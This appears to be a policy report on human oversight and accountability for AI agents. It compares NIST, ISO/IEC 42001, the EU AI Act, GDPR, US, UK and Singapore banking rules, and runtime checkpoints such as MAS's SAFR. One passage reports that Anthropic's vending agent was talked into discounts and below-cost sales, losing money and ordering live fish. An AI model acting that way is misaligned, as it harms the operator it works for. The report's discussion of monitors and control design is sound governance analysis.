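The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, and organisations cannot be certified against it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with ISO/IEC 42001. NIST published the framework in January 2023 and organised it around four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (understand the system and its setting), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). A 2024 supplement for generative AI added more than 200 suggested actions.

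NIST's framework addresses human oversight more directly than the titles of ISO's controls do. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their oversight processes, and assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. The payments company could apply the second recommendation immediately by writing down who stops the agent at six on a Friday evening.

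The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, extends NIST's four functions to agents. It recommends matching oversight to an agent's autonomy, setting clear points where people can intervene, and preparing ways to shut an agent down. It also recommends several layers of containment, because current tests can't establish how a very capable agent will behave. The profile fits agents better than either of the older documents, but it is also guidance, and an organisation can claim to follow it without anyone checking.

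*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) is one independent author's proposal for deciding whether a company's agent is ready to use. It scores an agent from 0 to 4 on 12 dimensions, one of which is whether approval, escalation and review points are in the right places. A control that depends on human review scores 1, while a control that software enforces scores 3. To score 4, the company must also monitor the control and keep enough evidence to replay a decision. Under CAGE-1, an agent should score at least 3 on its high-risk dimensions before it goes live. Ranking software enforcement above human review seems about right, given how Anthropic's testers performed.

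In Sure's main example, a finance agent prepares a $75,000 payment under a policy that requires extra approval above $50,000. The software holds the payment and writes a receipt that records the requester, their authority, the policy version and the failed condition. Once a finance approver agrees, the same request goes through and a new receipt links to the old one. *AGL-1*, a companion paper (Sure, 2026), describes why such records matter: a customer-support agent may use an outdated policy, skip an approval and leave logs that can't be used to reconstruct what happened. Receipts like these would give an ISO auditor far better evidence than a list of names.

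The method proposed in *CAGE-1* has not been tested. The paper's table comparing scores with and without its controls has a column headed "Observed difference", but the paper describes the cases as illustrative scenarios, so these differences were not observed in practice. It suggests trying the method on three to five agents but reports no results from doing so. Companies can use the paper's questions without relying on its scores.

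### Do certified organisations have fewer incidents?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing AI incidents at organisations with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *LAAF* (2026) describes even the evidence on adoption as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. The best substitute is evidence on older management standards, which is mixed but somewhat encouraging.

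Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, were more likely to survive than similar non-adopters, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

The environmental standard, ISO 14001, offers a closer comparison because pollution, like a bad payment by an agent, can harm outsiders. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, examined more than 3,000 American facilities. After adjusting statistically for which facilities chose to join, they found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, found that certified facilities varied in how thoroughly they applied the standard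 and that the thorough ones performed better, but a buyer can't tell from a certificate how thorough a facility is.

There is little good evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, prevents breaches. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. But that scheme certifies specific technical measures, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, so the figure is better evidence for checking controls than for checking management systems.

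All such comparisons face a selection problem, because well-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose 100 careful firms each have a 5% chance of a serious incident each year, and 100 careless firms each have a 15% chance. Sixty of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones get certified. The certified group can expect 6 incidents among 80 firms, or 7.5%, and the uncertified group can expect 14 among 120, or 11.7%. The certified group's rate is about 36% lower, even though certification did not change any firm's risk in this example.

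Researchers try to correct for this by matching similar firms or following the same firms over time. Neither method fully works if managers seek a certificate while making other improvements. A certifier with a waiting list could do better by randomly choosing which firms to audit first, then counting incidents in both groups before the second group's audits begin.

Even if selection explains the whole difference between certified and uncertified firms, the certificate may still be useful to buyers because it would identify careful firms. In that case, though, certification would not make a careless firm careful, which is presumably the effect a company paying for it wants.

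### New York's compulsory audits

Making audits compulsory would remove some of the selection, if companies complied. New York City has tried this with hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

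For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents in the law's early months. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. An outsider may be unable to tell whether the other employers broke the law, because an employer that doesn't use a covered tool has nothing to publish, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool is covered.

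Human oversight is part of that loophole. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. An employer whose recruiters weigh the software's score along with other factors can conclude that it needs no audit. If those recruiters nearly always follow the score, the employer avoids an outside audit even though its own human review adds little scrutiny.

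In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that enforcement had also been weak. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about the law never reached the right place. New York had no list of who the law applied to and no inspector who looked for violations, and an audit requirement needs both.

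### A shared language, or a folder of paper

ISO/IEC 42001 has practical advantages. A supplier and a buyer who both use it mean the same thing by an impact assessment or a nonconformity, and a company that already holds a security certificate can combine the audits. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that organisations can use certificates to meet procurement requirements, which spares a supplier from answering every customer's questions separately. The yearly audit visit may be the greatest benefit, because companies rarely reopen a decision about an agent that seems to be working, and a scheduled visit forces somebody to check whether the agent's permissions have grown.

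Matt Gantley, chief executive of UKAS, goes further in BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), predicting that accredited certification will play "an essential role" in strengthening confidence. He is not a neutral judge, because UKAS accredits the certifiers.

The complaint about paperwork comes partly from within the industry. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a vendor's guide, quotes a practitioner who regularly sees a strong AI policy with half the controls marked "not applicable" and no evidence behind it. The practitioner adds that auditors check this first. The worst cases may therefore fail, but subtler ones probably pass. For example, a company can hold every meeting, file every assessment and approve every payment on time even though its reviewers read almost nothing.

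Certifiers could make that harder without any change to the standard. Stage 2 already lets them observe work and ask for records of how well controls perform. For the payments agent, they could ask how many planted bad invoices the reviewers caught last quarter, and look more closely if the organisation has no answer.

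## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide which of its agent's actions a person should review. The European Union's AI Act removes part of that choice for some uses of AI, including hiring and lending. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies these uses as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee them effectively. Most of the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027, after lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay them.

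### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate risk category for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system but are not necessarily high-risk. A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or part of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

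An agent that can only read and rank CVs is on that list, while one that corrects customers' addresses, pays corporate suppliers or writes code for a rental-booking system is not, however much damage it could do. But under IMDA's risk factors, the coding agent would probably count as much riskier than the CV reader.

Adding a human reviewer does not stop an AI system from being classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a tool that ranks job candidates for recruiters, who may override its rankings. The tool is still high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision.

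*Article 6* exempts systems on the Act's high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for someone else's assessment. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, are never exempt. The European Commission's draft guidelines exempt software that schedules interviews but not software that scores candidates' answers. A provider could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring agent into a scheduler, a CV reader and a ranker, because the Commission would assess linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

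General office agents can also count as high-risk. If a provider markets an agent for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Terms of service that forbid hiring decisions won't change this if the provider's advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

These guidelines are a draft of the Commission's interpretation of the law, and even the final version won't be binding. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The final version was expected by the end of the year, according to a vendor's blog (Secure Privacy, 2026).

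### Later dates and missing standards

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), based on amendments proposed in late 2025, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in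 development. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance in the meantime.

The Commission must also still publish guidelines on the oversight duties themselves. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guideline on human oversight, which providers can use as a starting point.

Systems already on the market before the new dates will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of the same type and model. A supplier could therefore launch a hiring agent in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk rules until it makes a significant design change. Suppliers often replace an agent's underlying model, however, and the exemption could end if that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

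Once the rules apply, the provider of a recruitment agent will assess the agent's compliance itself before putting it on sale. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment, so an employer that wants independent evidence about a recruitment agent has to arrange for it.

### A recruitment agent in Europe

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer has to assign people to oversee it.

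Suppose an employer in Germany uses a recruitment agent modelled on X0PA's. The European setting and all the figures are hypothetical. The agent ranks 400 applications for one job and proposes 20 for the shortlist. A recruiter approves or changes the shortlist, and a manager interviews the shortlisted candidates and chooses one. The agent is high-risk because it filters applications and evaluates candidates, even though it never makes the final choice.

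The employer is normally the deployer, but it becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employee who sets up a general office agent to rank job applicants could therefore make the employer responsible for the agent's design. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help in such cases, for instance by disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored such a restriction could take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

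### Article 14, item by item

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* lists five things overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't prescribe particular features, so the table shows one reasonable way to meet each requirement in the German example.

| Overseers must be able to | The software | The recruiter | The employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Flags unusual careers and thin histories, where it is less reliable | Reads flagged applications in full | Trains recruiters on these weaknesses |
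| Remain aware of automation bias | Shows the application before the score | Notes a view before seeing the ranking | Allows enough time and plants test applications |
| Interpret the output correctly | Links each score to passages in the application | Checks that the passages support the score | Explains which criteria matter for the job |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Keeps all 400 applications open and records changes | Adds or removes candidates | Does not penalise disagreement with the agent |
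| Intervene or stop the system safely | Stops and holds unsent messages | Stops the agent when something looks wrong | Keeps a manual way to process applications |

The requirement on automation bias is weaker than it looks. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and a warning on the screen might be enough. But overseers can know about the bias and still rely too heavily on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also doubt that anyone could easily enforce a duty about awareness. In the German example, the provider can hide the scores until the recruiter has read an application, but it cannot stop the employer from giving her only an hour to finish the shortlist.

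Overriding is hard because the recruiter has to know that something needs changing. If she looks only at the 20 proposed candidates, she can remove a weak one but will not find a strong one among the other 380. Reading all 400 applications at three minutes each would take 20 hours. Reading the top 20 and a random 40 of the rest would take three. If 19 of the 380 deserved a place, her sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one. She would not find all 19, but finding one would give her a good reason to distrust the ranking and look further.

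A stop button also has to leave the system "in a safe state". Suppose the agent sends rejection emails as it ranks applicants, and the recruiter stops it after 150. The software has stopped, but 150 people think they have been rejected, and some may accept other jobs. The provider can avoid this by holding all rejections until a person approves the shortlist, but it has to make that choice during design.

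Providers should also repair known faults, not rely on oversight alone to catch them. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after a provider has met the other requirements, including risk management. If tests show that the agent marks down people who took time off to care for a child, the provider should correct the ranking, not just ask recruiters to watch for the problem.

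The Act requires a second person to check the system's output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Hiring has no similar rule, so one recruiter can approve the whole shortlist.

### What the employer has to do

*Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter probably lacks authority if she needs her manager's permission to depart from the AI system's ranking of candidates, and lacks support if she has 30 vacancies to fill by Friday. The Act doesn't, however, set a minimum time for a review.

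The 2026 amendments softened a separate training duty that covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The amendments did not change the stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems.

Employers also have to monitor the agent. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, they must promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately. Somebody has to compare results across many jobs, because bias, such as that against disabled applicants, may not show in a single shortlist. The amendments let deployers process sensitive data, such as health information, to detect such bias,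 but only if it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough.

The employer must keep any of the agent's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If the logs are on the supplier's servers, the contract should give the employer access. Six months may be too short for hiring, because the best evidence could be gone if a rejected candidate complains in the seventh month. Data-protection law limits how long personal data can be kept, so the employer needs a reason to keep the logs longer.

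Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers. In the German example, that would include employees who apply for an internal vacancy. The employer must also tell external candidates that they are subject to the system. A good notice would explain that an agent ranks applications, that a recruiter decides the shortlist, and how to ask for a person to review an application, rather than just say that recruiters "may use technology". Member states can give workers more protection, according to the copy of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

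An employer that used AI to score how carefully each recruiter reviewed applications would have a second high-risk system, because Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour. The employer would need to apply the same duties to that tool. Recording the results of planted applications in a spreadsheet would not trigger these duties, though data-protection and employment law would still apply.

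Public bodies generally have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A private employer in this example would more likely need a data protection impact assessment, which existing law requires for processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The provider must supply information to help the employer with this assessment. The employer should do it before configuring the agent, because the employer may conclude that the agent should not send rejections at all.

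### Whether the law fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems that should operate largely without people. Their opening example is a small vending business that Anthropic asked Claude to run in its office. The agent found products that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to people who asked. A later version did better there, but when the Wall Street Journal tried it in its offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

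A person reading one of the agent's replies might have seen only a generous discount. The losses and the failure to recognise that customers were exploiting the agent both arose over a series of decisions. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks remain fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to an identifiable company. All of these assumptions hold less well for agents that adapt, use outside tools and depend on several suppliers.

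The criticism is strongest for the right to override an "output". A ranking is plainly an output, but it is less clear whether the term also covers every search, message and tool call an agent makes to produce it. If it does, overseers will have more to review than they can read, and if it covers only the final result, they may intervene too late. The 2026 amendments did not settle this, because they left Article 14 unchanged. They mention agentic AI under emerging technologies in a list of technical codes for assessment bodies.

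Other parts of the Act are more flexible than the criticism suggests. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and it doesn't require approval of each step. The draft guidelines also consider the combined purpose of linked agents. In hiring, most harm occurs at a few recognisable points, such as when a candidate is left off the shortlist or rejected. People can review those points even if the agent took thousands of steps to reach them.

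It is harder to find points where a person can review an agent's work when each small action affects somebody immediately. The draft guidelines treat an AI system as high-risk if it withholds delivery slots from couriers who accept fewer jobs. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 such decisions an hour. By the time a supervisor reverses one, the courier has lost the work. The platform would have to rely mostly on limits it sets beforehand.

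### Would limits set in advance satisfy Article 14?

Baum and colleagues propose a scheme in which people set an agent's rules in advance and inspect its records afterwards. It builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automatic systems, in which the supervisor has five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. The scheme shifts much of the work from monitoring to planning, teaching and learning.

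The plan must cover the purposes behind individual actions. Baum and colleagues describe a self-driving car that brakes and merges correctly but ignores its owner's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Similarly, a recruitment agent might score every CV consistently but miss that the employer wants to attract people returning to work after a long break. Because the agent lacks the background a human recruiter could pick up from colleagues, the employer has to state its aims explicitly and check how the agent applies them.

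In the German example, the employer could let the agent read and rank applications and request missing documents. The agent's rules could forbid it from lowering scores for career breaks, and require it to send applications with unusual career histories to a recruiter and hold every rejection until the recruiter approves the shortlist. After each vacancy, the recruiter would inspect the records and suggest changes to the rules.

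Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use" and can override or stop them. Setting rules and then leaving the agent alone would not satisfy this requirement. Baum and colleagues reserve live intervention for the cases that their rules identify, and they treat setting rules, acting and inspecting as phases of the system's operation. They describe this arrangement as "arguably in line with" Article 14.

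That seems right for the German employer, provided rejections are held back and the recruiter can still change any ranking. Letting the agent send rejections overnight would be much harder to defend, because someone could reverse a rejection only after it had reached the candidate. Courts and regulators have not yet had to apply these duties. Laux also co-wrote the work on anticipatory oversight, so it is not an independent answer to the problem he and Ruschemeier identified.

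The proposal also changes who the overseer is. A recruiter may handle individual cases, but a head of personnel is likely to write the rules that decide most of them. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets the rules must answer for the results even without being at fault, because they could have taken precautions. They mean moral responsibility, not legal liability. Still, an employer using this approach should count the head of personnel among its overseers and give that person the training Article 26 requires.

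Employers that write detailed rules for a high-risk agent also risk becoming its provider if those rules change the agent substantially. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when this happens. Until they appear, it is safest to set rules within a range that the provider has tested and described in its instructions.

### The limit on fully automated decisions

The employer can't wait until December 2027 to involve people, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies and the AI Act leaves it in force. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Rejecting a job application can be such a decision. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the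 exception is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A decision may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, an AI agent's ranking of job applicants could count as the decision if the recruiter nearly always follows it.

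The 380 applicants outside the proposed shortlist are the difficult cases. If the recruiter approves the 20 names without opening the other files, the employer can say that a person chose the list, but nobody considered most of the people it rejected. Reading a sample of 40 files tests the ranking but leaves 340 applications unread. Spending one minute on each of the 380 would take a little over six hours, which may be worthwhile for a job that attracts many applicants with unusual careers. If the employer instead relies on one of the exceptions, it must offer a human review. The reviewer should see the original application and be free to reach a different result.

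The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in a 2025 paper that people often overestimate how well humans monitor automated decisions. The UK, which is outside the AI Act, now defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Its data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they use. An employer in the EU or the UK could help show that its recruiters were really involved by keeping records of which applications they opened and how often they changed the ranking.

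## Banks and boards: who answers for an agent's decisions

Records of which applications a recruiter opened can show that a person took part in a decision, but not who answers for the arrangement when it fails. The AI Act doesn't require an employer to name a responsible executive. Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they rely on statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. American regulators developed guidance on who checks a model and who may forbid its use. British regulators can also fine the manager responsible.

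### How a bank checks a model

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk of harm from relying on a wrong model or using a sound one for the wrong purpose.

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates how likely borrowers are to default. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank records it in an inventory of models that are in use, in development or recently retired. People who neither built nor use the model then validate it by examining its theory and data and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, chance alone would rarely move the total more than about 30 from the expected 200. A total of 320 would therefore mean that the model is wrong, or that something such as a recession has hit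 many borrowers at once. The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because borrowers and the economy change.

The guidance also called for control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. Its underlying principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough knowledge, incentive and influence to get changes made. Validators don't provide effective challenge if the head of lending can overrule them whenever a launch is due.

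### What replaced the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 document on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and governance, but the OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), says generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope" because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of both.

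The new guidance is also less strict about the models it does cover. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG (2026) explains that regulators can still criticise a bank if insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents remain subject to supervisors' general expectations for risk management and governance at any bank, even though the guidance leaves them out. But those expectations don't cover how to validate an agent, and an opinion piece in American Banker criticises leaving bankers to work this out for themselves.

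The guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates. This would exclude much of what agents do anyway, since an agent that drafts a memo or moves money doesn't necessarily estimate anything. The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules, such as a program that limits an agent's payments. If an agent consults a credit-scoring model before preparing a loan, the guidance presumably still covers the scoring model, but not the agent or the program that limits its payments.

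The UK defines a model more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has model risk principles that took effect in May 2024 and cover models with qualitative output. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar checks for important rule-based methods. The principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, but they could well cover an agent that writes risk assessments at one of those banks.

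### Validating something that chooses its own steps

The four parts of the 2011 approach are still useful for agents, but each requires more work.

| Part | A credit model | An agent that prepares loans |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Purpose, version, owner | Also its tools, permissions, instructions and the supplier's model version |
| Validation | Compare predicted and actual defaults | Test whole tasks, including the steps taken, and try to break the software limits |
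| Monitoring | Watch for predictions drifting from results | Also watch blocked actions, unusual sequences and supplier updates |
| Refusal | Return to the old model | Withdraw the agent's credentials and have staff ready to do the work |

Validation changes the most. A credit model produces one number from a fixed set of inputs, and a validator can rerun it. An agent may take a different route each time, and what it reads at one step affects the next. If an agent has five reasonable choices at each of ten steps, it has almost 9.8 million possible routes, and testing 1,000 of them covers about 0.01%. Most may be harmless, but the validator can't establish that by testing so few.

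A bank also cannot always compare a prediction with an outcome. It eventually sees whether a borrower repays or defaults, but it may never learn that an agent overlooked a forged document.

As with CDL's hotel figures, validators can establish more by testing a limit that software enforces. If the payment software rejects every transfer above $50,000, they can test that directly, however the agent arrived at the transfer. They need sampling only to assess the agent's judgement within the limit.

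The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has backed a design based on this idea. In July 2026 it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), which it developed with financial firms. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for actions such as starting payments, submitting trades and approving credit. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes the paper as a shift from static oversight of models to controls that apply when a system acts.

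SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the checkpoint draws on a store of the firm's controls, keeps a tamper-evident log, and has four possible outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe. A bank might automatically execute a $400 transfer between a customer's own accounts, escalate an $80,000 payment to a new recipient, and deny any payment to a sanctioned person.

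The checkpoint has to assess the command itself rather than the agent's explanation of it, as Claude Code's classifier does. A bank that escalates too many payments to people will recreate approval fatigue. SAFR is an industry proposal. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what future guidance will require.

There is a strong case for controls that work at the agent's speed, because a validator who checks once a year can do little about risks that develop quickly. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned in June that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

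A bank also can't apply its checkpoint to an agent it doesn't recognise. An agent that signs in with a customer's password looks to the bank like the customer, much as PocketOS's agent looked to Railway like an authorised engineer. AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports a warning by MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, that there are too few safeguards for consumers to give agents their login details.

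### A manager with a name

Model risk management can identify a faulty model without showing which executive should have acted. The UK introduced its Senior Managers regime for banks in March 2016, after the financial crisis had shown how hard it was to hold individual bankers responsible. It later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms.

Regulators approve each senior manager before the person starts. The firm gives each manager a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms also keep a map showing how the managers' responsibilities fit together. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove that failure, so a breach alone doesn't make the manager liable.

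In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. The supplier had assured TSB that it was ready, and TSB had not adequately checked those assurances.

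An executive is in much the same position when an AI agent comes from an outside supplier. Suppose a British bank's chief operating officer is responsible for payments, and an agent sends 200 customers' money to the wrong accounts. The regulator could ask whether she knew what the agent was permitted to do, whether she had seen independent test results, and what she did when staff reported that they had no time to review its payments. To answer the second question, she would need stronger evidence than a supplier's brochure, such as minutes showing that she had delayed the launch until testers could attack the payment limits.

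Delegating a task doesn't remove a senior manager's responsibility for it. Under the regime's conduct rules, she may delegate only to an appropriate person and must oversee how that person does the job. An agent is not a person, so the rules most naturally mean that she has to delegate running the agent to an employee and supervise that employee.

There is little good evidence on how much the regime has improved decisions. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of firms said it had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. Fines against individuals have also been rare. The regime's main practical benefit may come before any fine, when a manager asks for the test results because she knows her name is on the document.

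### Regulators' positions on agents

British regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, consulted on AI in 2022, and most respondents considered existing governance rules sufficient. In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan to introduce extra rules for AI. The senior manager responsible for an activity at a British bank is therefore also responsible for any agent that carries it out.

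In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI that could harm consumers. The request was sensible because "reasonable steps" is a flexible test, and a manager can't easily tell in advance whether meeting it takes 100 test conversations or 10,000.

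On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which apply to all financial institutions and explicitly include agents. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that boards and senior managers must oversee AI effectively, with clear accountabilities, including by setting how much AI risk the firm will accept. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) adds that firms answer for AI that other companies develop or operate for them.

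According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements for oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those for controls over an AI system's life cycle apply from October 2028. A bank could therefore have to name who is accountable for an agent a year before it has to meet the detailed expectations for testing it. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents is needed.

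MAS's guidelines are supervisory expectations, not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect how MAS assesses it. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) notes that firms may tailor their approach to their own risks. This is reasonable for a sector that includes global banks and small advisers, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the firms.

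In November, Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, asked why anyone would give an agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). There is a good case for tighter limits, because an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times and has no career at risk, while a portfolio manager makes a limited number of trades a day and can lose a career over a reckless one.

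### OCBC: what a signature on a wealth memo should mean

Private banks have to establish how their clients became wealthy, because the money may come from crime. In July 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million over their links to a large money-laundering case. Their failings included poor checks on clients' wealth and failure to follow up on discrepancies in the documents. Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking subsidiary, was not among the nine.

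Bank of Singapore uses agents to prepare these checks. According to the case study published by IMDA, the agents extract information from documents such as tax submissions, property records and dividend statements, draft a source-of-wealth memo, and check it. Each agent has a narrow task and starts only when a set workflow triggers it. People review the work at critical points, including after the agents assess the financial documents. Designated reviewers approve the final memo, and the agents don't decide whether to accept the client.

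Bank of Singapore (2025) reports that the time to write a memo fell from ten days to one hour, with greater accuracy and consistency. OCBC's annual report, *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data*, describes the system as AI that can "autonomously execute tasks within governed boundaries", while the case study emphasises that it only supports decisions. Both descriptions can be accurate, but much of a reviewer's judgement depends on which facts are in the memo, and the agents now make the first selection of those facts.

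Suppose a client declares wealth of S$20 million, including S$3 million in dividends from a family company. The company's annual reports show that it paid S$300,000 a year for ten years, which comes to S$3 million. The drafting agent writes that ten annual reports support the figure, and the checking agent confirms the total. But the client owned only 40% of the company for the first six years. The client's share was S$720,000 for those years and S$1.2 million for the last four, a total of S$1.92 million, which leaves S$1.08 million unexplained.

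A reviewer who reads only the finished memo would find nothing wrong with it. To notice the gap, she needs to see:

- the page behind each figure, and the calculation that links them
- who owned the asset, and when
- which documents came from the client and which from an independent source
- any documents that are missing, or that the agents could not read
- how much of the wealth remains unexplained

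She also needs to be able to send the memo back without justifying the delay to a sales team. The case study doesn't specify who the final reviewers are. Relationship managers usually benefit from opening accounts, so compliance should give the final approval.
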